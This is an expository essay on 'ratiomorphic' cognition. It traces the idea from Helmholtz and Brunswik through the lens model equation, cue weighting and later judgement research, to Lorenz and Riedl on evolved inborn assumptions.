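# Ratiomorphic Cognition: Rational-Looking Behaviour Without Conscious Deliberation

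## What ratiomorphic means and where the idea came from

"Ratiomorphic" is a psychologist's term for something that has the form of reasoning although nobody consciously reasons. The standard example comes from vision. A woman sees a parked car, side-on, from 200 metres away. The car is about four and a half metres long, but its image on her retina is less than half a millimetre long. A toy car four and a half centimetres long, two metres from her eye, would cast an image of the same size. The image alone therefore doesn't determine the car's size, yet she immediately and effortlessly sees a full-sized car.

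Psychologists call this achievement size constancy, and a little geometry shows why it looks like an inference. For an object that is small compared with its distance, the visual angle it takes up, measured in radians, is roughly its size divided by its distance:

angle ≈ size / distance

The car and the toy both span an angle of 0.0225 radians, or about 1.3 degrees. Multiplying the angle by the distance gives the size, so a psychologist can write out what the woman sees as the conclusion of an argument: the thing spans 1.3 degrees and is 200 metres away, so it is four and a half metres long. The woman would not recognise that argument as hers. She has not measured an angle, and if someone asked how she judged the size, she would probably say that she looked.

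Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), a psychologist who trained in Vienna and then moved to Berkeley, coined the word for such cases. Later writers, especially the ethologist Konrad Lorenz and the zoologist Rupert Riedl, extended it from perception to evolved cognition in general. The word now implies several claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as support for the others.

### Helmholtz's unconscious inference, and Brunswik's objection

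The idea that seeing involves inference is older than the word "ratiomorphic". The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave it its best-known form in the third volume of his handbook of physiological optics (1866), calling it "unconscious inference". He thought the senses deliver only signs of external objects. The perceiver learns from experience which objects usually go with which signs. When the signs recur, the mind passes to the object, much as someone applies a learned generalisation to a new instance, but the perceiver notices only the result. The woman on the road has learned how images relate to distances by walking up to many things, and this knowledge serves as the general premise of her inference.

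Brunswik kept much of this. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), which he finished shortly before his death, he still held that a researcher can describe perception as a kind of statistical reasoning, and he acknowledged the similarity to Helmholtz. But he denied two things.

Brunswik denied that the premises and derivation of an unconscious inference "must originally have been given in consciousness". He was rejecting the view that such an inference starts out conscious and becomes so fast with practice that people stop noticing it, as when a driver no longer thinks about the gears. If perception worked this way, every adult who sees cars at their true size would once have had to work sizes out consciously, and Brunswik saw no reason to assume that.

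He also denied that perceptual inference is foolproof. A valid deduction from true premises cannot go wrong, but perception relies on cues, which are imperfect signs of facts about the world. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of today's temperature, which is a cue for a weather forecaster. Haze is another cue. It usually indicates that an object is far away, but on a hazy day a nearby object can look hazy too. The best anyone can do on such evidence is to place a good bet. Brunswik therefore preferred "a mere 'ratiomorphic' rather than a fully rational model of achievement", and noted that the word is a hybrid of Latin *ratio*, reason, and Greek *morphē*, form.

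Ratiomorphic means having the form of reasoning without the conscious premises or the reliability that people expect of explicit reasoning. Brunswik did not think explicit reasoning was safe from error either. *Replication and Pedagogy in the History of Psychology VI* summarises his view that quick perceptual estimates are nearly always close to the truth, while explicit reasoning is more often exactly right but can be wrong by a wide margin.

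Brunswik quotes only Helmholtz's famous phrase here, so the passage is better evidence of what Brunswik wanted his own word to exclude than of what Helmholtz believed.

Brunswik did have some data on consciousness. The Brunswik Society's *Complete bibliography of the publications of Egon Brunswik* (2022) reprints his abstract of a 1941 survey in which a subject reported what was in view at irregular intervals during normal activities. The reports covered 93 objects, from a few millimetres to more than 100 metres in size and from 25 centimetres to about 1.5 kilometres away. The subject and the experimenter each estimated the object's size, visual angle and distance, and the experimenter then measured them. With the natural link between large objects and large images removed, the estimates correlated with the measurements at .95 to 1.00 for size and for distance. Correlations involving the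 size of the retinal image were between 0 and .7.

The two observers were excellent at judging size, the conclusion of the supposed argument, but poor at judging visual angle, one of its premises. Brunswik also reported "some indication" that the distance the visual system used to determine an object's size was relatively independent of the distance the observers stated. If it holds, this second finding is more telling, because someone who multiplies an angle by a consciously estimated distance will carry any error in the distance over into the size. But the abstract gives no figures for it, there were only two observers (one of them the experimenter), and a poor estimate of a visual angle may show only that people have little practice with angles.

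### Purpose without consciousness

Brunswik could talk about the "aim" of perception without referring to consciousness because he borrowed a definition of purpose from Edward Tolman, a Berkeley psychologist who had met him in Vienna in 1933. In his 1932 book, Tolman defined purpose by what an animal visibly does. He called behaviour purposive if it is persistent and docile. Behaviour is persistent if the animal keeps going, by one route or another, until it reaches a certain end. It is docile, in the old sense of teachable, if the animal reaches that end by better routes over repeated trials. A rat that tries alley after alley until it finds the food, and takes fewer wrong turnings the next day, meets both conditions.

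Brunswik argued that perception meets them too. Its goal is to map the surroundings accurately into the organism. When a usual cue is missing, perception reaches the same goal through other cues. It can also acquire new cues and lose old ones, which he discussed in a full chapter. He concluded that the study of perception does not need to refer to consciousness, though he granted that introspective methods could speed it up.

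The argument works, but it shows that perception is purposive only in a weak sense. Tolman's criteria describe a pattern in behaviour and are deliberately easy to meet. A thermostat shows something like persistence and fails the criteria only because it never learns. The argument therefore leaves open whether the purpose belongs to the woman on the road or only to her visual system, and whether having a purpose involves anything more than showing this pattern.

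### When the word appeared

Accounts of when the term was coined differ by a couple of years. Some cite Brunswik's 1952 monograph, *The Conceptual Framework of Psychology*, which does contain the idea. Wolf (2005), in *Brunswik's original lens model*, quotes a passage that uses the word "quasi-rational" rather than "ratiomorphic". In it, Brunswik borrows the psychologist Edward Thorndike's comparison of a person who judges others by intuition to a device that computes a multiple correlation, which predicts one quantity from several others.

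When Brunswik gave a source for "ratiomorphic" in 1956, he cited papers from 1954 and 1955 rather than the monograph. The 1954 paper was a talk at the International Congress of Psychology in Montreal, "'Ratiomorphic' models of perception and thinking". The Brunswik Society lists it as a two-page publication in *Acta Psychologica* in 1955. Brunswik used the word again that year in a reply to critics in *Psychological Review*. The best date for the term is therefore 1954, unless an earlier use is found. The idea goes back at least to a 1937 congress paper whose title translates as "The principle of induction in perception".

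### A model or a process

In the title of his Montreal paper, Brunswik deliberately applied "ratiomorphic" to models. He contrasted his ratiomorphic model with the usual kind of explanation in psychology, the "step-by-step tracing of performance to identifiable processes", ending in physiology. In the 1955 reply, which Wolf also quotes, he called his lens model (a diagram in which many scattered cues converge on one judgement as a lens gathers rays) "a ratiomorphic explication of achievement", as opposed to a mere reduction of it to physiology or physics. He still saw value in the tracing, which he called the study of tactics and assigned to experiments that set one cue against the rest, for instance with a stereoscope. He himself studied strategy, meaning which facts about the world the organism gets right, how often, and what use it makes of the available evidence.

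"Ratiomorphic" can describe either a researcher's account of what an organism achieves (the **model reading**) or what goes on inside the organism (the **process reading**).

The parked car shows how much the two can differ. The woman's visual system might register the angle and the distance and combine them. Or it might recognise the object as a car and assign it the usual size of a car, without using distance. For ordinary cars on ordinary roads, her answers would be equally good, and the same ratiomorphic model would fit them. On the process reading, only combining angle and distance counts as the inference that the geometry suggests. Correct answers about normal cars can't show which process she uses, however many there are, so an experimenter would have to intervene, for example by parking a half-size replica on the road.

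Lorenz used "ratiomorphic" to describe a process. He had been a student in Vienna when Brunswik was assistant there to the psychologist Karl Bühler. In a manuscript of the 1940s he was still using Helmholtz's phrase, but after the war he adopted Brunswik's word for the same thing. For Lorenz, a ratiomorphic process is evolved neural machinery that uses sensory data as evidence, combines it with built-in assumptions and produces a conclusion, which is the only part that becomes conscious.

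The change of reading also changed the word's meaning. Lorenz defined rational processes as conscious ones, whose steps a person can inspect and check, which makes ratiomorphic processes unconscious by definition. Brunswik did not require them to be unconscious. He said that a researcher can describe organisms' grasp of stable facts as statistical reasoning whether that grasp is "intuitive" or explicit, and his title refers to models of perception *and thinking*. If "ratiomorphic" describes a model, it can apply even to a model of a conscious calculation.

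Brunswik was not entirely consistent in his use of the term. Hursch and Schneider's *Index* (1998) to the 1956 book lists "ratiomorphism" on three pages. On two of them he is talking about a model. On the third, in the closing definition of perception, he calls perception itself a "ratiomorphic subsystem of cognition", which sounds much more like Lorenz. A reader who saw only that page would adopt the process reading and could quote Brunswik to support it.

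### Four questions in one word

Even when the two readings are kept separate, someone who calls a piece of behaviour ratiomorphic may be answering any of four questions. Does the behaviour fit a rational norm? Is the process behind it structured like an inference, with something that serves as premises and something that depends on them as a conclusion? Is the process conscious? Are the reasons the agent's own, or do they exist only in an observer's account of why the behaviour makes sense?

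The answers vary independently, as a few cases show.

| Case | Fits a rational norm? | Structure of an inference? | Conscious? | Agent's own reasons? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A surveyor computes the car's length from a measured angle and distance | Yes, if the sums are right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The woman sees the car at its true size | Very nearly | Depends on the mechanism | The result is, the steps are not | Apparently not: she just sees it so |
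| A gambler bets on red because black has come up five times running | No | Yes, a bad one | Yes | Yes |
| A chain hung between two posts settles into the shape that puts its weight lowest | It fits a rule for minimising | No | No | No |

Fitting a norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for reasoning. The chain's shape is the solution to a problem that takes a mathematician some effort, but nothing in the chain works out that solution. The gambler does reason, but gets the answer wrong.

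A reason can also be a person's own without any conscious reasoning. A driver who brakes for a child before she has had time to think can say afterwards that she braked because of the child, and most people would accept that as her reason. Her visual system also used some cue to how near the child was, but people would not normally call that cue one of her reasons.

**Deliberation** is weighing considerations for and against options or conclusions to settle on one. It is narrower than reasoning. The surveyor reasons but has nothing to weigh, because the angle and the distance leave only one answer. He deliberates if he then wonders whether to trust his reading or walk down the road and measure the car.

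In the 1990s, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious". A state is **access conscious** if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. It is **phenomenally conscious** if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee or has a toothache. A state that is conscious in one sense is normally conscious in the other, but philosophers dispute whether this is always so. A common example is a person who notices the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops. She may have been phenomenally conscious of the hum all along without being able to report it.

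Brunswik did not make this distinction when he denied that the premises of perception must at some point have been conscious. His survey data bear only on access, because he compared the distance that vision seemed to use with the distance people could state.

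## How perception infers from uncertain cues, and how its errors differ from those of calculation

The woman who sees the parked car at its true size can judge its size and distance only from the light that reaches her eyes from the car, the road, the hedge and the houses behind. Brunswik used the lens model to describe how accurate such judgements are and what their accuracy depends on. He also ran a small experiment that compared the errors people make when they see a size with those they make when they calculate it.

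### From the object to the judgement

The left of the diagram shows the property being judged, here the car's length. Lines fan out from it to a column of cues in the middle, because one property of an object has many effects on the senses. More lines run from the cues to a single point on the right, which represents the judgement. Brunswik put numbers on the lines. According to Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, the comparison with a lens came from his colleague Fritz Heider, who had no interest in measurement.

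The number on a left-hand line is the cue's **ecological validity**, which is the correlation between the cue and the fact across the situations the organism actually meets. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two don't go up and down together at all.) Ecological validity is a property of the environment, so a researcher can measure it without a perceiver. Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student whose unpublished figures Brunswik printed, picked random spots in random pictures from a popular magazine and estimated how far each had been from the camera. Spots higher up in the picture tended to be further away, with a correlation of about .6. The number of distinguishable things between two spots correlated at about .4 with the difference in their distance, and brightness correlated with distance at only about .2. Seidner had 75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue, so the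 figures are rough, but they give an idea of how unreliable even a good distance cue can be.

The number on a right-hand line is the **cue utilization**, the correlation between the cue and the judgement. It can be higher or lower than the cue's validity. Brunswik thought that in many social stereotypes, people give a cue far more weight than its validity justifies. A person's height, for example, correlates with IQ at only about .10 or .15. He argued that in a well-adjusted organism, the most valid cues should also have the most influence.

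He had little data to test this with. He had to take his evidence on the influence of distance cues from a 1925 laboratory study in which Schriever showed people stereoscopic drawings with contradictory cues. The strongest cue was one object partly covering another. The difference between the two eyes' images, which textbooks often treat as the main cue to depth, only just matched perspective and shading combined. But Schriever designed the drawings as he chose, so nobody knows whether the ranking holds on an ordinary street.

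Brunswik compared one cue with both actual and judged distance in the same everyday situations. Among objects longer than ten centimetres, retinal image size correlated at −.34 with actual distance and at −.47 with judged distance. A large image was a weak sign that the object was near, and the perceiver treated it as a fairly weak one.

Since no distance cue is reliable and few are always present, an organism that depended on only one would often judge distance badly. If the woman covers one eye, she can no longer compare the images from her two eyes, but she still has perspective, overlap and the car's height in her field of view. In fog she loses other cues and keeps the nearby ones. This is **vicarious functioning**: one cue substitutes for another, and the judgement stays much the same. Brunswik also applied the term to action, so it covers the rat that tries alley after alley for its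 food. Wolf quotes a late paper in which Brunswik said that an organism must use many cues when their validities are imperfect, and should favour the more valid ones when cues conflict.

Inferring from uncertain cues requires some sensitivity to how often a cue is right. Brunswik found this sensitivity in rats that made a short series of runs through a T-shaped maze, with food on one side more often than on the other. The rats didn't clearly distinguish the two sides when they held food on 67 and 33 per cent of runs, but did when the figures were 75 and 25 per cent.

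### Size judgements in everyday life

**Achievement** is the correlation between the fact and the judgement, shown as the arc that joins the two ends of the lens. Brunswik's survey of everyday sizes measured it for vision. The survey had one main subject, a university student, and used the 93 objects, out of 174, that lay at right angles to her line of sight.

The student's judged sizes correlated with true size at .99. The size of the retinal image, the most obvious cue, correlated with true size at only .70, and even that overstates how useful the cue is. People can't focus on anything nearer than about 25 centimetres, so very small objects always cast small images. When Brunswik left out the 34 objects below ten centimetres, the correlation between image size and true size fell to .14, while the correlation between judged and true size was still .95.

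A correlation of .99 sounds like near-perfect vision, but it partly reflects the range of the objects. The largest was about 100,000 times as long as the smallest, and Brunswik correlated the logarithms. Suppose the logarithms of the true sizes had a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical object was ten times larger or smaller than the average one. A correlation of .99 would then leave errors with a standard deviation of

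√(1 − .99²) ≈ .14

logarithmic units, which is an error of nearly 40 per cent. The student's worst estimates were in fact out by a factor of three or four. Correlations also ignore constant errors, and someone who saw everything at twice its true size would score a perfect 1. Brunswik did look at the errors themselves, and found a slight tendency to underestimate distant objects, in the direction of their small images.

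The experimenter who accompanied the student did equally well, with a correlation of .993. In 1951, Dukes tried a version with a six-year-old boy, interrupting him 14 times to ask him to point out other things the same size as the one he was looking at. The boy often chose things at quite different distances, including houses and trees. Across his 67 matches, the sizes he picked correlated at .991 with the true size and at .09 with the size of the retinal image, so retinal size can't explain this result either.

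### The lens model equation

Achievement doesn't show why a judge does well or badly. Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the lens model from perception to expert judgement. In 1955 he compared ten clinical psychologists' estimates of 78 patients' IQs with the patients' scores on a standard test. Each psychologist had judged all the patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median achievement was .47, but this figure alone doesn't show whether the psychologists misread the inkblots or the inkblots contained little information about IQ.

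In 1964 Hammond and two colleagues published an equation for separating such possibilities, which the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker put into its usual form:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

To use it, a researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the true values as well as possible, and the other predicts the judge's answers as well as possible. The terms are correlations:

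- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the true values and the judgements.
- R_e is how well the cues predict the truth when they have the best weights.
- R_s is how well a fixed set of weights reproduces the judge's own answers. It drops when she treats the same evidence differently from one day to the next.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge's weights resemble the best ones.
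- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge picks up something true that the weighted sums miss, such as a cue that the researcher forgot to list.

The equation follows from scaling the true values and the judgements to a standard deviation of 1, then splitting each into the part that the cues predict and a remainder. The predicted parts have standard deviations R_e and R_s, and the remainders have √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²). A remainder from a regression is uncorrelated with the cues, so the predicted part on one side can't correlate with the remainder on the other. This leaves the covariance between the two predicted parts and the covariance between the two remainders, which are the two terms of the equation.

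Suppose two weather forecasters use cues that predict tomorrow's temperature with R_e = .80, and C is zero for both. Anna knows how much each cue matters (G = .95) but applies this knowledge erratically (R_s = .70), so her achievement is .95 × .80 × .70 = .53. Ben is very consistent (R_s = .90) but weights the cues poorly (G = .74). His achievement is .74 × .80 × .90, also .53, but he needs different help. If a clerk applied Anna's average weights consistently every day, R_s would become 1 and achievement would rise to .76. Doing the same with Ben's weights would raise his achievement only to .59, because the weights would still be poor. With C at zero, neither forecaster can exceed .80, however skilled, because the cues contain no more information than that.

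Anna's problem seems to be the more common one in practice. According to Sundh (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, one of the main lessons of this research is that inconsistency usually limits human judgement more than bias does.

The equation also helps interpret the size survey. If a researcher lists only one cue, the retinal image, then R_e is .70, and G is 1 because there is only one weight to get right. The student's judgements followed true size so closely that they must also have correlated with the image at around .70. The first term is then .70 × .70 = .49, so the second must supply the other .50 to reach an achievement of .99. Both square roots in the second term are .714, so C must be about .98. The student was therefore using other sources for nearly all the size information that the retinal image lacks.

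The weighted sums belong to the model reading: they describe the judge's answers, however she arrives at them.

### How much weight each cue should get

Brunswik's advice that better cues should count for more gives only a ranking. Statistics gives exact weights for one simple case. Suppose two cues each yield an estimate of the same length, neither is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the first estimate gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combination (the square of its standard deviation) is

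w² · σ₁² + (1 − w)² · σ₂²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two estimates. This is smallest when each estimate's weight is proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of its variance.

Say that vision gives 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 1, and touch gives 13 centimetres with a standard deviation of 2. The inverse variances are 1 and ¼, so vision gets a weight of .8 and touch gets .2. The best estimate is

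.8 × 10 + .2 × 13 = 10.6 cm

and its standard deviation is √(1 / 1.25) ≈ 0.89. That is better than vision alone, even though touch is only half as precise. A plain average of the two, 11.5 centimetres, has a standard deviation of 1.12 and is worse than ignoring touch altogether. So having more cues helps only if the weights are sensible.

This weighting depends heavily on the assumption that the two estimates have independent errors. If their errors correlated at .5, the best weight for touch in this example would be exactly zero, because touch would add nothing to what vision supplied. A cue with decent ecological validity can thus warrant no weight if a better cue is present and has the same errors. Brunswik's rule that utilization should follow validity is only safe when the cues are reasonably independent.

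Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the weighting rule on people in 2002. Their subjects judged the height of a ridge by looking at it, feeling it, or both, and the apparatus could present slightly different heights to the eye and the hand. Ernst and Banks first measured how variable each subject's judgements were with one sense alone. They used these measurements to calculate how much weight the subject should give each sense when using both, and how much less variable the combined judgements should be. Then they degraded the visual display in steps. Subjects relied mostly on vision when the display was clear and shifted towards touch as it got worse, by about the predicted amounts. Their combined judgements were also more precise by about the amount predicted.

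This is much stronger evidence than showing that people are accurate, because the predictions came from separate measurements and could easily have been wrong. It shows that the combination follows the rule closely under these conditions, but it doesn't establish whether the brain computes a statistical estimate to do this.

### Seeing a size and calculating it

Averaging over many cues reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. Suppose an estimate of distance is an average, on a logarithmic scale, of five equally weighted cues, and one of them is wrong by a factor of two. The estimate is then wrong by a factor of 2^(1/5), or about 15 per cent. By contrast, if someone calculates size as angle times distance and the distance is wrong by a factor of two, the size is also wrong by a factor of two. If they misplace a decimal point, it is wrong by a factor of ten.

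This helps explain Brunswik's contrast between quick estimates and explicit reasoning, which he illustrated by giving undergraduates two versions of a size-constancy problem. In both, the correct answer was 8 centimetres, and matching only the size of the retinal image would give 16. In the perceptual version, 28 students judged a real object in the laboratory with all the normal distance cues. In the other, 27 students answered the question in a later examination, with enough figures to calculate the answer. The two groups overlapped, and all the students had already learned what size constancy is and how such experiments usually turn out.

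| | Seeing (28 students) | Calculating (27 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean answer (geometric) | 8.95 cm | 14.7 cm |
| Exactly right | No marked peak at 8 cm | 13 of 27 |
| Shape of the answers | One compact, roughly normal heap | A tall spike at 8 cm, a smaller one at 16 cm, and some answers far away |
| Spread (standard deviation) | – | More than ten times that for seeing |
| Constancy ratio | .84 | .12 |

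The constancy ratio measures how far the answers have moved from the size of the retinal image towards the true size. If B is the true size, P is the size that would match the image, and *s* is the mean answer, then

constancy ratio = log(P / s) / log(P / B)

A ratio of 1 means perfect constancy, and 0 means that people matched the image. The perceivers' ratio is log(16 / 8.95) / log(16 / 8) = .252 / .301 = .84. The calculators' ratio is log(16 / 14.7) / log(16 / 8) = .037 / .301 = .12.

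The calculators' ratio of .12 is misleading because the mean doesn't describe any of them. The ratio implies almost no size constancy, yet 13 of the 27 gave exactly the right answer, 8 centimetres. For the group's geometric mean to reach 14.7 centimetres, the other 14 answers must have had a geometric mean of about 26. The worst answer in the examination was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, and a single answer that much too large would raise the geometric mean of 27 answers by 29 per cent. The perceivers' ratio of .84 is a fair summary, since most of them saw the object as slightly too large.

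The students in the smaller spike at 16 centimetres had correctly calculated the size that would match the retinal image, but that was not what they had been asked for. Brunswik compared calculation to a railway junction, where a train runs just as smoothly to the wrong town if the points are set wrongly. He thought perception was safer than intellect, which was more likely to get people killed.

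It is hard to put that much weight on 55 answers. Brunswik himself warned that the two tasks were analogous rather than identical, because the examination question stated the distance while the perceivers had to pick it up from cues. He added that other tasks might well show the opposite pattern. The groups also differed in that only one sat an examination. Exact hits are rare whenever people answer on a fine scale, so some of the difference may come from how they gave their answers. Each student gave only one answer, so the ten-fold spread among the calculators is between people, many of whom probably used different methods, and it can't show what one person's errors would look like over many attempts.

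### Later tests of the idea

Peters, Hammond and Summers returned to the comparison in 1974 in a short paper on intuitive and analytic thinking. They kept Brunswik's scoring, which measures an error by its distance from the correct answer. This assumes that the size of an error is what matters. The student who answers 16 centimetres has made a large error by this measure, but a researcher who wants to know how the student reached that answer would learn more from the fact that a particular wrong rule produces exactly 16.

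In 1987 Hammond and his colleagues addressed a different weakness by having the same people use each method. They asked highway engineers to judge the attractiveness, safety and capacity of roads from film, from bar graphs and with formulas the engineers had to construct. Judging a road's attractiveness from film encourages intuition, while calculating its capacity from a formula encourages analysis. The intuitive and mixed approaches were often at least as accurate as the analytic one, and the engineers did best when the approach suited the task. By then Hammond saw intuition and analysis as the ends of a continuum, with most professional judgement somewhere in the middle. If he was right, most of it should not produce either of Brunswik's two patterns in a pure form.

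A way to measure such mixtures arrived in 2021, when Joakim Sundh, Peter Juslin and two colleagues at Uppsala University proposed the "precise/not precise" model. It starts from a candidate rule, which turns the information in the question into an answer. On each trial, one of two things happens:

- with probability 1 − λ, the person gives exactly the rule's answer;
- with probability λ, the person gives the rule's answer plus a random error from a normal distribution.

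The rule doesn't have to be the correct one. When λ is near 1, almost every answer contains some error, as Brunswik expected of perception. When λ is near 0, most answers are exact, with occasional errors.

In the first experiment, each person made 50 judgments of area. Some read a triangle's base and height as numbers, others saw the triangle on a screen, and others saw an irregular blob. Sundh gives the median λ as .05 for the numbers, .86 for the visible triangle and .92 for the blob. The difference between the numbers and the blob replicates Brunswik's contrast well, this time with many answers per person.

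The visible triangle shows how easily λ can mislead. Its sides were whole numbers of centimetres. People apparently estimated them by eye, rounded to whole centimetres and then calculated the area, so they got the exact answer when both estimates were right. If the sides had been 4.3 and 6.7 centimetres, the same method would almost never have given the exact area, and λ would have been higher even though people were thinking in the same way.

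The second experiment used only numbers, so there was no perceptual noise. In one task, participants judged the value of a lottery ticket from the chance of winning and the prize. One participant gave the exact expected value (chance times prize) in 25 of 32 cases and was far off in the other seven. In an ordinary regression, which assumes some error in every answer, this person appears to multiply the expected value by 1.6. The precise/not precise model recovers the plain multiplication of chance by prize, with an error rate (λ) of .22. Another participant generally offered less than the expected value and was never exact, and for this person the two analyses agree. Intuition in Brunswik's sense therefore also occurs in purely numerical tasks.

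However, the evidence only partly supported his claim about the size of errors. When the Uppsala group compared seeing with calculating, people who were exact more often also made larger errors when they were wrong. This relation disappeared in the numerical tasks. Perhaps vision is unusually good, and intuition about lotteries lacks this protection against large mistakes.

### What an error pattern can identify

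The best use of error patterns so far may be on the bat-and-ball puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball therefore costs 5 cents, but about 60 per cent of people say 10 cents. Psychologists usually call this a quick intuition that people fail to correct with slower reasoning. Sundh points out that in two published experiments around 95 per cent of the answers were either 5 or 10 cents. People who were estimating would give more varied answers, including some like 8 or 12. He concludes that both groups were calculating, and that the larger group did the wrong sum, subtracting a dollar from $1.10.

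The argument is evidence against the wrong answer being a rough guess, but it is less convincing as proof of calculation. The puzzle's wording nearly gives the answer "10 cents", so a person could read that number off without subtracting anything. Prices also come in round amounts, which makes spikes likely however people reach their answers. The spikes do show that the wrong answer has a definite source that many people share.

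Response speed is the other common test for intuition, and it may sort people into different groups than their error patterns do. Collsiöö (2024), a conference poster on judgement from the same line of research, reports no support for the slower response times that a "fast and slow" account predicts.

Exact answers can come from memory as well as from calculation. In many experiments people learn to judge new cases from examples, and a standard model assumes that they compare each new case with the examples they remember and base their answer on the similar ones. The model often fits the answers well, and psychologists took this as evidence that people were making such approximate comparisons. Sundh reports that when the Uppsala group examined the errors, many participants turned out to be giving exact answers that they had apparently memorised. The model fitted both these participants and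 those who compared cases, so its good fit had hidden a difference that the errors revealed. This is a success for Brunswik's idea, but the exactness came from rote memory, which involves no inference.

Roughly normal errors suggest that many small influences add up, but they can also come from strict arithmetic on noisy inputs, as with the visible triangle, or from a researcher's mistake. If a person follows one rule exactly but the researcher tests for a different one, nearly every answer misses the prediction and λ is high. A low λ is therefore stronger evidence than a high one, because people are unlikely to match a complicated rule's exact predictions repeatedly by accident.

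Error patterns are of limited help for the parked car, because the woman's answers would cluster tightly around four and a half metres whether her visual system uses the distance or simply recognises a car.

Researchers can infer even less about consciousness from errors. An estate agent pricing a house may consciously weigh the garden against the damp for half an hour and still be 10 per cent too high or too low every time. When someone reads "7 × 8", the exact answer, 56, usually comes to mind without deliberation.

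## Where the built-in assumptions come from: Lorenz and Riedl on evolved inference

An inference needs premises, but the woman who sees the car at its true size doesn't seem to have supplied any. Helmholtz thought people learn such premises by walking up to things. Konrad Lorenz thought people inherit the most general premises, and that natural selection explains why these are mostly good.

Lorenz first argued that the mind's built-in assumptions come from evolution in 1941, when he was a professor in Königsberg, Immanuel Kant's city. Kant had held that space, time and concepts such as causality are *a priori*, meaning that they don't come from experience, because nobody could have an orderly experience without them. He had also held that they reveal nothing about things as they are in themselves. In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology*, Lorenz accepted the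 first claim but rejected the second. He argued that people have these forms of thought before any experience of their own for the same reason that a fish has fins before it hatches. In his view, our ways of organising sensations evolved to suit the properties of the world, just as fins evolved to suit the properties of water.

Animals vary, and those whose built-in assumptions served them badly left fewer descendants. Our ancestors didn't learn about space and pass the lesson on, an idea Lorenz thought completely misleading. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* compares the environment to a chisel, which removes what doesn't fit but has no vision of the statue. When biologists say that a species has "learned" something over millions of years, they mean a long series of such removals.

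Lorenz wrote that studying human reason without asking what it is for would be like writing a theory of the Leica camera without looking at any photographs. The camera exists before every picture it takes and determines the picture's form, as Kant said the mind does with experience. But the camera's design makes sense only because there are things to photograph. Lorenz called the inborn forms of thought "inherited working hypotheses", which had held up through long use but could still be wrong.

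These arguments rely mostly on analogy, and a fin is not much like a premise. A more direct test is to raise an animal without the relevant experience and see whether it still makes the assumption. Under light from above, a bump is bright at the top and dark at the bottom, and a dent is the other way round. Light from below reverses the pattern, so telling bumps from dents by their shading requires an assumption about where the light comes from. In 1970, Wayne Hershberger raised chickens in cages lit from below, and they still responded to shading as if light came from above. This contradicted their own experience, so they had probably inherited the assumption. That is good evidence for one inherited premise in one species, but it doesn't establish that humans inherit an assumption about causality.

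### Seeing one shape in many images

Lorenz's fullest description of an unconscious inference is in "Gestalt perception as a source of scientific knowledge" (1959). Gestalt perception means perceiving a pattern as a whole, and his simplest example is form constancy. When an object turns, its image on the retina keeps changing shape, but the observer sees one object with one shape. Suppose someone on the far side of a room slowly tilts a dinner plate. The inference would go like this:

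- Evidence: the image is a circle, then an ellipse three-quarters as high as it is wide, then an ellipse half as high as it is wide.
- Assumption: solid objects keep their shape when they move.
- Conclusion: this is one round plate, which has tilted by about 41 degrees and then by 60.

The angles come from the height of the image, which shrinks with the cosine of the tilt. Without the assumption that the plate keeps its shape, the same images would also fit a rubber disc that somebody is squashing. The observer is aware only of a plate tilting, and most people would be surprised by how thin the elliptical image gets.

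Shimon Ullman proved in 1979 that three views of four points on a rigid object are enough to determine how the points are arranged in space, apart from a mirror-image ambiguity, provided the views are from far away and the points don't all lie in one plane. Without the assumption of rigidity, no number of views is enough, because the object could bend in any way between views.

Lorenz noted that an experimenter can fool the process by setting up a situation in which its assumption is false. Hans Wallach and D. N. O'Connell had published a good example in 1953. They cast the shadow of a bent wire on a screen, and the shadow looked flat as long as the wire was still. When the wire turned, observers saw a rigid object turning in depth, although the screen showed only a flat shadow changing shape.

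An observer who knows about the trick will still see a solid object. Lorenz's test for a rational process is whether the person can check its assumptions and steps. Perception fails this test because the observer can't find the faulty premise and withdraw it. Induction from recorded cases passes because a scientist can list her cases, look for weak ones and show the list to a critic. Lorenz thought that perception is reliable under normal conditions, but that we should trust induction when the two conflict.

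Lorenz had a professional interest in the distinction because ethologists spent years watching animals, and critics thought that watching without measuring was poor science. He replied that Gestalt perception is good at discovering unexpected patterns, which induction can then confirm or refute. He admitted in the same paper that this division was too simple, since measurement itself depends on Gestalt perception.

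Lorenz also thought that Gestalt perception needs training and differs between people, so not all of its premises can be inborn. His main book on knowledge, *Behind the Mirror* (1973), treats life itself as a process of acquiring knowledge, but it gives Gestalt perception only about six pages and doesn't explain how the inherited and learned parts fit together.

### Riedl's inborn hypotheses

Rupert Riedl, who followed Lorenz closely, tried to specify the inherited premises in *Biology of Knowledge* (1980, English translation 1984) and called the whole set the "ratiomorphic apparatus". According to Jordan (2017), in *Physik und Biologie der Erkenntnis*, its expectations concern probability, comparability, causes and purposes.

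Riedl thought of inborn hypotheses as very simple programs that work where they evolved. *Evolutionäre Erkenntnistheorie und das Friedensproblem* (Riedl, 1988) describes the female tick, which needs mammalian blood. She identifies mammals with two checks, although zoology students struggle to distinguish early mammals from late reptiles. She drops when she detects butyric acid, and if she lands on something at 37 degrees, she bites. When Lorenz's colleagues tried to imagine how she could go wrong, they came up with a boulder on a steep sunny slope, warmed to exactly 37 degrees, against which a boar had rubbed itself before leaving.

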